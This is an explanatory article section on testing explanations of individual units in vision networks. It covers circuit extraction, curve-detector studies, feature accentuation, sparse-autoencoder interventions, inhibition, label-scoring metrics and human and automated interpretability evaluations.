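They kept the connections with the highest scores, set the others to zero, and did not retrain the network. They tested all 896 channels of the last three convolutional layers in a version of AlexNet trained to concentrate its weights in few connections. With about half of the relevant connections left, every channel's activations still correlated above 0.99 with the originals. With 20% or fewer left, the results varied widely between channels.

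The scores can also come from selected images only. One channel in that network responded to both terrier faces and metal cylinders, so Hamblin and colleagues extracted one circuit from the terrier images and another from the metal images. As they removed connections, each circuit lost its response to the other kind of image before its own. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer connections but diverged in later layers. As a control, they randomly split a mixture of both kinds of image and extracted a circuit from each half. These circuits overlapped heavily and worked about equally well on both halves.

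A researcher could apply this procedure to full and masked images:

1. Extract one circuit from full images that activate the unit, and another from masked versions of the same images.
2. Run both kinds of image through both circuits, at several circuit sizes.
3. Extract two more circuits from random halves of the full images, to measure how much circuits differ by chance.

If the full-image circuit preserves the unit's response to full images but not to masked ones, the response to masked images probably depends on connections outside that circuit. In the fur and dots example, a circuit extracted from full photographs would drop the dot channel and give 0 on the scattered pixels.

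However, setting connections to zero masks part of the network, which can disturb the layers above just as a fill does. Circuits also have the same ambiguity as subsets of pixels. If two connections can each do the same job, several small circuits may preserve the response equally well, and one may score higher than the others for no important reason.

### How similar the routes should be

There is no agreed threshold for calling two routes the same. Geirhos and colleagues do not set one, and can judge the synthesised pictures only because the similarity was so close to 0 in most layers. Hamblin and colleagues compared the terrier and metal circuits at the smallest size that kept the target activations within 15% of their original values on average, but they chose that limit for this particular comparison.

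A single number for similarity would be hard to justify, because similarity depends on the layer. Early layers detect edges and colours that almost every image contains, so two routes can look similar there even if they differ later. Just below the unit, both images must produce a strong input to it, which can also make the routes look alike. The middle layers are usually more informative. Similarity also falls as the researcher hides more of the image, even if the unit does use the part that remains.

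The result also depends on how a route is defined. Suppose a mask keeps only the shaded eye and the nose of the toy face, and one channel detects eyes anywhere in the image. The positive contributions were 8 from the eye channel and 4 from the nose on the full face, and are 7.2 and 4 on the masked one. If the researcher matches contributions by channel, the shared part is 11.2/12 = 0.93. If they also require the same position, only the nose counts, and the shared part is 4/12 = 0.33. The first figure is more useful for learning what kind of feature the unit detects, and the second for learning which eye activated it.

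Calibrating the comparison is therefore better than picking a threshold in advance. For the lower end of the scale, the researcher can compare the full image with a different photograph under the same mask. For the upper end, they can take a planted unit whose rule is known, keep only the part of the image that the rule needs, and measure how similar the activations remain when about as much of the image is hidden as for the natural unit. If the natural unit's similarity falls within the range for planted units in the middle layers, and the full-image circuit still responds to the masked image, this is reasonable evidence that the unit used the selected part. If the similarity is near the lower end, the part is sufficient but probably does not explain the original activation. If the similarity is in between, the researcher should hold the newly active channels at their full-image values and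 check whether the unit stays active.

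## Does the region show which property matters?

If the selected region passes every test so far, an auditor has good evidence that the unit responded to the dog's eye. But masking hides the eye's colour, texture and round outline together, so the auditor still doesn't know which of them mattered.

### What a mask cannot separate

Let c be 1 if the eye has its normal colour and 0 if not, let s be 1 if it has its normal shape and 0 if not, and compare four made-up units:

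| What the researcher does to the eye | Colour: 10c | Shape: 10s | Either: 10·max(c, s) | Both: 10·min(c, s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Masks it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes only its colour | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Changes only its shape | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Keep and removal tests provide only the first two rows, which are the same for all four units. More fills or control regions won't distinguish the units, because even a perfect mask would give the same numbers. The last two rows together identify each unit. With texture as a third property, there are eight combinations to try.

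Smaller masks help a little to separate shape from colour. Hiding half of the eye breaks its outline and leaves some of the colour, but it also reduces the coloured area. Edits that target one property have side effects too. Turning a photograph grey can erase the border between a red area and a green one of equal brightness, which removes a shape along with the colour. Shuffling small tiles of the image destroys the outline but creates new edges between the tiles.

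Some units respond to a relation between two areas. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons in early layers that react to a change from fine to coarse detail in a particular direction. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) suggests that these neurons help a network find object boundaries, especially when the background is out of focus. In a photograph of a dog in front of a blurred lawn, a correct highlight would run along the edge of the dog, and most people would label it "fur" or "outline" rather than a change in detail.

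A removal test could mislead the researcher further. A flat grey fill has no fine detail, so painting half of a picture of gravel grey creates a transition from fine detail to none, the kind that activates these neurons. The activation could rise from zero even though the researcher only removed gravel.

### Drawing the stimulus

A researcher can vary one property at a time by drawing the images. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) did this in *Curve Detectors* for ten neurons in an early layer of Inception-V1. They believed that each neuron responded to curves at its own preferred orientation. But many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of them, 3b:379, showed clocks, and a highlight on the rim of a clock fits the label "clock" as well as "curve".

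The researchers drew curves on a plain background, varied the orientation and radius, and recorded the neuron's activation for each combination. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, so the neuron could respond strongly without a clock. Its activation depended on the curve's orientation, but it responded to a wide range of radii. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

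Tightly curved lines activated the neuron over a wider range of orientations than gently curved ones. We would expect this of a curve detector, because tighter curves contain more directions, ranging from only one in a straight line to all of them in a full circle.

A neuron that responded to any line with the right slope might also pass this test, so Cammarata and colleagues drew angles made of two straight lines. The neuron responded weakly when either line matched the preferred direction, and most strongly when the whole angle looked most like the preferred curve. They then rounded off the corner in steps, and the peak activation rose with every step. This steady rise is much harder to explain by some other property than a single comparison between a curve and an angle would be.

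Drawings look very different from photographs, so the researchers also rotated photographs that activated the neurons. Rotation changes orientation but leaves colour and texture almost intact. Each neuron's tuning curve, which plots its activation against orientation, was bell-shaped. As one neuron's activation fell, the neuron that preferred the next orientation became more active.

Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. His four groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation, and images with no curve. The groups separated well by activation, but the neuron was active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted the images by activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

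Other images account for the remaining 45%. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this to noise and to faint curves that the labelling missed. To look for missed curves, they calculated what each channel in the layer below contributed to the neuron and made pictures of the result. Many of the pictures showed faint curves. This is plausible evidence, but weaker than the drawings, because someone who expects curves will probably see some in an ambiguous picture.

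### What the drawings can miss

Barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or radius sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. Testing only a few drawings could therefore be misleading, so researchers should sample each property finely and look at the overall pattern.

A second problem is that a property test can't show the effect of properties that nobody varied. In the next layer, neuron 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward curves, except that it also responded at two other angles. Photographs that activated it suggested that it was better described as a detector for the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Testing it with more drawings of flat curves would have measured the odd responses more precisely without explaining them.

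One way to test the whole account is to build the unit from it. Olah and colleagues describe how the curve neurons combine earlier line detectors and simpler curve detectors. They report that a circuit with every weight set by hand from this description behaved much like the original. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the handmade and natural neurons on drawn curves and finds that the handmade ones approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. A wrong account of the mechanism would probably not reproduce that whole pattern.

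The match on drawings doesn't prove that the two would agree on photographs. The natural neurons also have many small weights whose purpose Olah and colleagues don't understand, and these could affect responses to stimuli that the drawings didn't include. The researchers accept that their evidence can't rule out a rare second kind of image that activates the neurons.

This work is slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. Deeper units need more elaborate stimuli, which researchers can sometimes make. For a unit that seems to respond to dogs' heads, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a head from different angles.

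### Properties that neurons share

None of the ten curve neurons responded to curves at certain orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the latents on the same kind of drawn curves. Some latents closely matched known neurons, and others responded at the missing orientations. The network represented those missing curves across several neurons.

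Gorton also found two properties that shared a location. One neuron responded to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The autoencoder split the neuron into one latent for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur, both at the same orientation. On a photograph of a dog against the sky, the same highlight could be correct for both latents, although only one depends on fur. Gorton presents these as examples from a very early study and does not estimate how common they are.

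### Exaggerating a photograph

Drawing a stimulus requires a guess about which property to draw. Hamblin, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, avoid the guess by editing a real photograph to raise the unit's activation and then looking at what has changed. If x₀ is the photograph and x is the edited image, they maximise

E_τ[ f(τ(x)) − λ·‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖ ]

Here τ is a random crop with added noise, which the method applies to both images, and h is the set of activations in an early layer. The first term rewards a high activation. The second keeps the edited image's early-layer activations close to the original's, and λ sets the weight of this term. The method averages over 16 random crops at every step.

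With no penalty, the edits spread across the whole picture, and with too large a penalty, almost nothing changed. Measuring the distance in pixels produced faint patterns all over the image, while measuring it in a deep layer let the optimiser add new objects. Measuring it in an early layer gave the most useful edits, which mostly exaggerated details already in the image. In a photograph of a barber's shop that the network had classified as a truck, the edit showed that the network had treated a wrinkled curtain as the side of a truck.

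However, the edit shows what would raise the activation, which may differ from what produced it. Hamblin, Fel and colleagues took an iguana photograph that strongly suppressed the class "school bus" and edited it to raise the school bus score. School bus features appeared, although the network had detected none in the original. The edit can also fail to show features that did produce the activation, because a picture that already fits the unit perfectly won't change at all.

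The toy face unit, f = max(0, 8·max(e1, e2) + 4n − 6w − 2), could mislead in the same way. It gives 6 on a picture with one eye and no nose. An optimiser could raise this to 10 by drawing a nose, and a viewer might conclude that the unit had responded to a nose in the original.

To deal with this, *Feature Accentuation* shows the edits only where a separate attribution method finds evidence for the unit. The brightness scale of the attribution map comes from many images, so a picture with no evidence can stay blank. This should hide the school bus, but it makes the result depend on a highlight that also needs testing. Even in a correctly chosen region, the optimiser can add a new property, such as a darker pupil, and the map can't show whether the unit responded to darkness in the original image.

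### Does the edited image use a natural route?

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a synthesised picture can activate a unit by a different route through the network than photographs do. Hamblin, Fel and colleagues therefore correlated the activations for edited photographs of a class with those for real photographs of the same class, and averaged the results over the layers. Activations for ordinary synthesised pictures correlated poorly with those for real photographs. By this measure, the edited photographs were on average more similar to real photographs of the class than the real photographs were to each other.

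This is good evidence that the edits avoid the worst problem with synthesised pictures, but part of the similarity comes from the method, because each edit starts from a photograph and the penalty keeps an early layer's activations close to their original values. The experiment also used class outputs, so it doesn't show that edits for hidden units are processed like natural images.

The edits could also work through a pathway that other natural images use but this photograph did not. Hamblin, Fel and colleagues note that the settings that best matched the class did not keep the edited image especially close to its original, and that the method may use pathways found in other images. To explain one photograph, a researcher should therefore compare the edited image with that photograph as well as with others of its class.

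They also tested whether the edits helped people predict a unit's responses. Participants saw a photograph that activated a unit for an unusual reason, then chose which of two similar images would activate the unit more. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with the unit's top images, and 58.4% with the edits. The paper reports a significant advantage for the edits (p = 0.021), but this is hard to reconcile with the standard errors of about 5 percentage points that its table gives for each figure. The edits may well help, but this experiment is weak evidence that they help more than the unit's top images.

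### Turning a latent up and down

Two SAE latents can fire on almost the same patches of the same photographs even if one responds to whether a pattern is present and the other to how dense it is, so a highlight would look the same for both. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) changed SAE latents directly in two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and used a decoder to show the effect as a picture.

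For latent k at patch p, let z be the activation, w_k the direction that the autoencoder adds to the patch's vector when the latent is active, and h_p the original vector. The intervention is

h′_p = h_p + (γ − 1)·z·w_k

Setting γ to 0 removes the latent's contribution, setting it to 1 leaves the contribution unchanged, and setting it to 4 multiplies it by four. Adding only this difference avoids introducing the autoencoder's other errors. Gu and colleagues change the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the latent's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. They pass the result through the encoder's last layer, and a separately trained decoder turns the output into an image.

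In one example, photographs with high and low activation suggested that a latent was related to pale tail feathers, but the cause could also have been the tail's position or the bird being in flight. When the researchers turned the latent up, the tail became whiter. This singled out color, which the photographs alone had not separated from position and flight.

To see whether such pictures help in general, they selected 1,000 latents for each combination of encoder and photograph collection, with five pairs of new images per latent. The images in a pair were very similar overall, but the latent was much more active on one of them. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, saw an explanation of the latent and predicted which image activated it more. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for DINOv3, in per cent:

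| What the model saw | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence based on top examples | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top examples and interventions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The interventions helped on the three specialised collections but hurt on ImageNet, where adding them to the top examples lowered the score by 3.3 points. With SigLIP 2, they helped a little on all four. On NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, adding them to the top examples raised the score by 1.9 points, while adding ordinary photographs with low activation raised it by 6.7. A researcher with limited time should therefore start with low-activation photographs, which need no decoder.

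The gains are small but probably not all due to chance. With 5,000 pairs, random variation would typically move each percentage by about 0.6 points, or more if a latent's five pairs tend to succeed or fail together. The choice of latents may matter more. In two smaller comparisons, each with 200 latents from DINOv3 on NABirds, top examples alone scored 70.6% and 63.4%. A two-point gain is therefore informative only when both explanations are tested on the same latents.

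Accuracy also doesn't prove that the model had identified the property. In the comparison that started from 63.4%, adding interventions to the top and low-activation examples raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% when the model saw the pictures. When it first had to describe the latent in one sentence, accuracy was about the same with the interventions (67.1%) as without them (67.3%). Gu and colleagues suggest that one sentence can't hold all the information. The model may also have matched pictures by general appearance without isolating a property it could name. An auditor who needs a label such as "white tail feathers" should therefore expect less benefit from the interventions than the gain in the picture-based scores.

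### What the decoder may add

A decoder has to turn any set of patch vectors into a picture, including altered ones that no photograph would produce. If birds with white tails usually had pale wings in its training images, the decoder might lighten the wings as well. The viewer would then see a property that came from the decoder's training rather than from the latent.

Gu and colleagues checked the pictures by feeding them back into the encoder and measuring the latent again. For single patch latents, the activation moved in the intended direction (up for pictures meant to show more of the feature, down for pictures meant to show less) only 64.4% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Anyone who inferred the property from those pictures could easily get it wrong.

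The decoder may not be the only cause. In a sparse autoencoder, one set of weights determines when a latent fires, and another determines the direction it adds to the patch's vector. The intervention displays the added direction. If the two sets of weights correspond to slightly different properties, even a perfect decoder would produce a picture that doesn't activate the latent.

Another experiment, on latents for DINOv3's summary vector, which combines information from the whole image, shows how much a decoded picture can differ from the change inside the network. Pushing the patch vectors along the plain gradient raised the target latent by 342.5 inside the network. But the strong push badly distorted the decoded picture, so re-encoding it gave a latent 18.5 below its starting value. A push of the same size along a combination of 256 patch latents raised the target by 99.8 inside the network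 and by 33.9 after decoding and re-encoding.

This suggests showing only pictures that move the latent in the right direction when the encoder processes them again. The researcher should also decode the unaltered vectors, as Gu and colleagues do, so that viewers don't mistake the decoder's ordinary errors for effects of the latent. A third picture, made with a push of equal size in a random direction, would show what the decoder does with any disturbance. If the tail turns white in that picture too, the latent doesn't explain the change.

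### Parts that hold the activation down

Part of an image can also lower a unit's activation, which is called inhibition. Removing the caption from a captioned face raises the toy unit's activation from 4 to 10, so a removal test can find the caption if the researcher looks for increases as well as decreases. A method that searches only for a sufficient region would leave the caption out, and the researcher would not learn that it had cut the activation by more than half.

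The ReLU often hides this effect. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, therefore look at the contributions before the ReLU. They multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the unit, then add up the positive contributions (excitation) and the negative ones (inhibition) separately. For the toy unit, whose constant is −2, this gives:

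| Image | Excitation | Inhibition | Before the ReLU | Output | Output without the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 0 | 6 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nose and caption | 4 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| Full face and caption | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The caption alone produces the lowest value before the ReLU, but removing it makes no difference to the output. Inhibition changes the output only when there is excitation to cancel. Hamblin and colleagues therefore recommend studying "maximally tense" images, in which excitation and inhibition are both large, instead of the images that inhibit a unit most.

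They also found that the most inhibiting images are hard to interpret. They showed 48 people six images that strongly activated a feature of Inception-V1 and asked them to pick the most activating and the most inhibiting of nine others. People could find the activating image in early, middle and late layers, but they found the inhibiting image significantly more often in the first layer than in the two later ones. In the first layer, the inhibiting image tends to show the same pattern with the colours reversed. In late layers, the most inhibiting images often seem unrelated to the activating ones.

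For the curve neuron 3b:379, some tense images contained a curve at the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve in another. A map with one colour for excitation and another for inhibition explains these images well. In other tense images, excitation and inhibition came from different channels at the same position. Both highlights fell on the same pixels, so a map couldn't show what was raising the activation and what was lowering it. To separate the two, Hamblin and colleagues synthesised one picture from the positive contributions and another from the negative ones.

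Large contributions of both kinds can also come from features unrelated to the unit. When a network stores more features than it has channels, the features overlap, and negative weights cancel the interference. Hamblin and colleagues showed this in small networks that output the absolute values of six inputs. With 12 hidden units, enough for an exact solution, each input affected only its own output. With fewer hidden units, inputs also excited unrelated outputs, and inhibition cancelled that excitation.

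Something similar may happen in Inception-V1. Among 20 randomly chosen units per layer, the images that activated each unit most were almost all different. But in deeper layers, the images with the largest total of excitation and inhibition were increasingly the same for many units, and often showed one obvious thing, such as a dog's face. A researcher who finds an image with a high total should check whether the total is just as high for other units in the layer. If it is, the inhibition may reveal little about the unit.

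### Absent parts

The toy unit gives 10 on a full face without a caption, partly because there is no caption to subtract 6. No part of the picture can show this. A second unit without the term −6w would give the same activation on the photograph and under every mask, as long as the fill doesn't look like a caption, but the two units would respond differently to a captioned face.

Real units have such terms. Cammarata and colleagues found that the photographs with the lowest values before the ReLU contained curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The neuron's full activation on a clean curve therefore depends partly on the absence of an opposing curve, but a highlight on the curve doesn't show that absence.

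To test whether the absence of a part, such as a caption, matters, the researcher has to add that part. The starting image should activate the unit strongly, because if the activation is already 0, adding a caption would change nothing. The caption also mustn't cover an eye or the nose. As a control, the researcher can paste a plain patch of the same size in the same place. If the activation falls from 10 to 4 with the caption but stays at 10 with the patch, the caption's content inhibits the unit.

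It is hard to know what to add to the photograph because so many things are absent from it. The unit's weights can narrow the search. A channel in the previous layer with a large negative weight to the unit can inhibit it whenever the channel is active, even if the channel is inactive on the original photograph. The researcher can collect images that activate that channel, paste crops from them into the photograph, and measure the unit again. This works best in early layers, where channels are easier to interpret. A channel deeper in the network may respond to several unrelated things, each of which needs its own test.

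## Does the explanation predict the unit's response to new images?

Suppose the earlier tests show that a unit responded to the dog's eye in one photograph, and to the eye's shape but not its colour. An auditor who labels the unit "eye" also implies that other images with eyes will activate it and that images without eyes will not. To test this, the auditor needs images that were not used to choose the label.

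### What the strongest images leave out

Researchers usually take their highlights from the images that activate a unit most. The unit was active on all of them, so they can't show whether it sometimes stays inactive when an eye is present, as the toy face unit does on a captioned picture with one eye and no nose. These images also leave out anything that activates the unit only moderately. If a unit outputs 10 for eyes and 5 for buttons, the 100 images that activate it most may all show eyes. Every highlight on them could be correct without revealing that the unit also responds to buttons.

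Moderate activations affect the network's performance. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and error on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of the total change. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. A photograph in the top 100 had nearly eight times the average effect, but almost all of a channel's influence came from photographs that most explanation methods don't use.

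### False alarms and misses

A unit can look like an object detector on the images that activate it most and do much worse on the rest. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded how units in AlexNet responded to 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. One unit in the first fully connected layer, fc6.1199, looked like a detector for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, which is above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues had required for an object detector.

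However, those 59 were less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection. Another 72 gave an activation of 0, and the rest covered the whole range in between.

A lower threshold includes more Monarchs but also many other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the share of Monarchs above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. The highest informedness for this unit was 0.82, but they report that more than 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs.

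Their other figures imply slightly less than 99% and show how both results can be true. With 72 Monarchs at 0, at most 94% of Monarchs can exceed the threshold, so an informedness of 0.82 means that at most about 12% of the other images exceed it. That 12% is about 88,000 photographs, compared with 1,169 Monarchs, so up to 98.7% of the images above the threshold show something else. Only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch, so even a low error rate on the other photographs produces far more false alarms than hits.

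Other units had the same problem. Gale and colleagues analysed thousands of units, including 233 channels of the last convolutional layer, and by their count at least 96% of the images above each unit's best threshold came from outside its class. They also looked at the three units that Network Dissection had matched most closely with buses in two newer convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Buses appeared in fewer than 75% of each unit's strongest images.

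These results are evidence against the labels more than against the units. A false alarm for "Monarch" could be a correct response to an orange-and-black pattern, and Gale and colleagues accept that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. Some false alarms may also come from the data, since ImageNet gives each photograph only one class, and a photograph of a butterfly on a flower may be labelled as a flower. But someone who switched off fc6.1199 to stop the network from using information about butterflies would also change its response to thousands of other photographs.

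### Scoring a general claim

A mask applies only to the photograph it was made for, so to test the explanation on new images, a researcher has to turn the highlighted regions into a general claim, such as "this unit is active when the image contains an eye". Someone who hasn't seen the activations then marks which new images fit the claim, and the researcher compares those marks with the unit's activations.

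Oikarinen and colleagues studied how to score the match between predicted and actual responses. Their methods evaluate text labels, so the researcher must first describe the highlighted regions in words. A poor score may therefore mean that the regions were wrong or that the researcher described correct regions badly.

Their example is the unit that is active on two dogs and a cat but silent on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the active images that fit the label. Precision is the share of the images fitting the label that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap ratio from Network Dissection, here counted in images instead of pixels:

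| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When raters look only at a unit's strongest images and say whether a label fits them, they are measuring recall. "Pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score, because the images that would separate them are the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which the raters never see. (Gale and colleagues call the same quantity precision, because they treat the unit as predicting the class, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as predicting the unit.)

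Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics in two ways. In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of the marks from the correct label, which makes it too specific, like "dog" in this example. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of marks by adding random images, which makes the label too general, like "animal". A good metric's score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on simulated units and on real units from vision and language models, and a metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every version.

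Five metrics passed:

- **Correlation** measures how closely the marks and the activations rise and fall together.
- **Cosine similarity** is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages.
- **IoU** is the overlap ratio.
- **F1** combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).
- **AUPRC** is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes.

Most of the others failed because real units are often active on very few images. For example, if a unit is active on 100 of 50,000 images, and a label marks those 100 correctly but also marks 100 others by mistake, recall is still 1. Accuracy is still 0.998, because the label is right about nearly all the images on which the unit is inactive, but IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

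The same calculation shows a weakness in top-and-random sampling, a popular shortcut in which half of the test images are those that activate a unit most strongly and the other half are random. Each random image has a 0.2% chance of carrying one of the 100 wrong marks, so about 95% of samples with 25 images of each kind would contain none, and their scores would not change. Correlation passed both checks on ordinary samples but failed the extra labels test with top-and-random sampling.

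Passing these checks is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each metric scored correct labels higher than incorrect ones, using units whose concept they knew, such as the class outputs. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, but only 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Recall scored 0.67. Cosine similarity came second, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation, which makes it risky to use alone.

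### Asking people to predict what matters

We can apply an explanation to new images by using a label, or by showing the explanation to people and testing whether it helps them predict the unit's behaviour. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, ran the second kind of test on 18 units of Inception-V1, from nine layers and two branches of the network. They defined a unit's activation as the average over its channel's activation map.

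Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit. Each copy had a 90×90-pixel square covered in the average colour of the pixels beneath it. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

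Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, saw different reference images for the unit:

- nine synthetic images optimised to activate it (feature visualisations);
- nine of the photographs that activated it most;
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images;
- photographs blurred everywhere except for the patch that mattered most;
- no reference images.

Each person answered 18 main trials. Zimmermann and colleagues report more than 12,000 trials in total, from 323 online participants and two experts, who were the paper's first authors.

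People shown synthetic images were right 67 ± 4% of the time (two standard errors), and those shown no reference images were right 60 ± 3% of the time. The other three groups scored between 66% and 67%, so the synthetic images had no significant advantage over ordinary photographs. The experts did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants, so lack of effort or understanding probably doesn't explain the low scores.

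Simple rules that used no information about the unit did almost as well. Choosing the copy that showed more of the main object was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied patch. People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but on most units they scored close to chance or just above it.

Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that feature visualisations give people a better causal understanding of a unit than simpler images do. They acknowledge that a square of fixed size can't cover an important region precisely. The trials used only photographs that activate the unit strongly, so the study provides little evidence about moderate activations.

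### Using the same design to test masks

The study was designed to compare feature visualisations with example images. The blurred photographs are the closest it comes to using masks, since they show people where the important patch is, but they didn't help more than the whole photographs did. This suggests that even a correct region may teach people little about a unit. The study doesn't test mask methods themselves, because the patches were fixed squares found by covering each position in turn.

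A direct test would change the reference images and keep the task. For each unit, one group would see nine photographs with only the selected regions sharp, and other groups would see:

- the same photographs without blur;
- the same photographs with the regions that the method selects for a different unit;
- the same photographs with the masks moved to other places;
- no photographs.

If people do equally well with regions for the wrong unit, the regions have not taught them anything specific to the right one.

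The two covered copies should come from a new photograph with no highlight. If the researcher highlighted the test photograph too, participants could pick the copy with the highlighted part still visible. Their choices would then repeat the removal test without showing that they had learned anything about the unit. Some test photographs should activate the unit only moderately. The researcher should repeat the trials with other fills.

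Such a study would need roughly 1,400 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 70%, even if all the answers were independent. The 2021 study had 900 per group. Answers about the same unit also tend to be similar, so testing more units would help more than recruiting more people for the same 18 units.

### Replacing the participants with software

Later work by members of the same team used an easier task, matching whole photographs. Participants saw some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. With natural photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model,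 and newer or larger models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. But performance fell sharply when the new photographs produced less extreme activations.

Participants can also match photographs without knowing which part the unit responds to. The photographs that most strongly activated one curve neuron often showed clocks, so a participant who wrongly believed that it detected clocks could still answer correctly by picking the photograph with a clock.

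Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated this task in 2024. In place of a person, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a measure of image similarity trained to match human judgements. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ the weakly activating ones, let q⁺ and q⁻ be the new images, and let s be the average similarity of an image to a set. The predicted probability of a correct choice is

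p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

where σ turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to human results. If q⁺ has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets, and q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.4, the expression in curly brackets is 0.3 − (−0.05) = 0.35. Because this is positive, the software favours the right answer. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

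Across the 767 units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to 0.82, the highest value that noise in the human results would allow. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, and new participants did much better on the ones predicted to be easy.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Each model's average score was between about 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). In a ResNet-50 that they tracked during training, the score rose sharply in the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and later replaces them with more complex ones.

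These comparisons mostly use the most extreme images, so a high score shows that a unit's strongest images look alike and differ from its weakest. It doesn't show that anyone has found the right region or label. This work has not produced a comparable automated version of the occlusion task.

### Checking labels on generated images

Recent methods can test a label by generating new images from it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the 20 photographs that activate a unit most, crops each one around the peak of the activation map, and groups crops that look alike. It uses a model that matches images with words to find possible labels for each group. It then generates images from each label and counts how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

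For one unit in ResNet-18, the first step produced two candidate labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the generated images of beards activated the unit, compared with 98% of those of curly coats. A researcher who looked only at the photographs that activated the unit most strongly could have accepted either label.

In ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' labels activated the units 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 50% for WWW, two earlier labelling methods. Part of this lead comes from discarding labels that score below the average before averaging the rest. Without this verification step, their method scored 73%. Testing the remaining labels on a new set of generated images would give a fairer figure.

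The test also measures only precision. "Curly dense coat" would still score 98% if the unit responded just as strongly to straight coats, or to carpets. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that evaluations based on generated images favour labels that are too specific, whereas judging a unit's strongest photographs favours labels that are too general. Using both would catch "dog" as well as "animal" in the pet example, although generated images may not activate a unit in the same way as photographs.

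In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) train sparse autoencoders on the patch vectors of vision encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP, then test whether an explanation of a latent predicts its activation on each patch. One model captions each patch of an image. A language model uses the captions and activations from five strongly activating images to generate an explanation of what the latent responds to. A language model then uses the explanation and the patch captions of ten other images to predict the latent's activations on those images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

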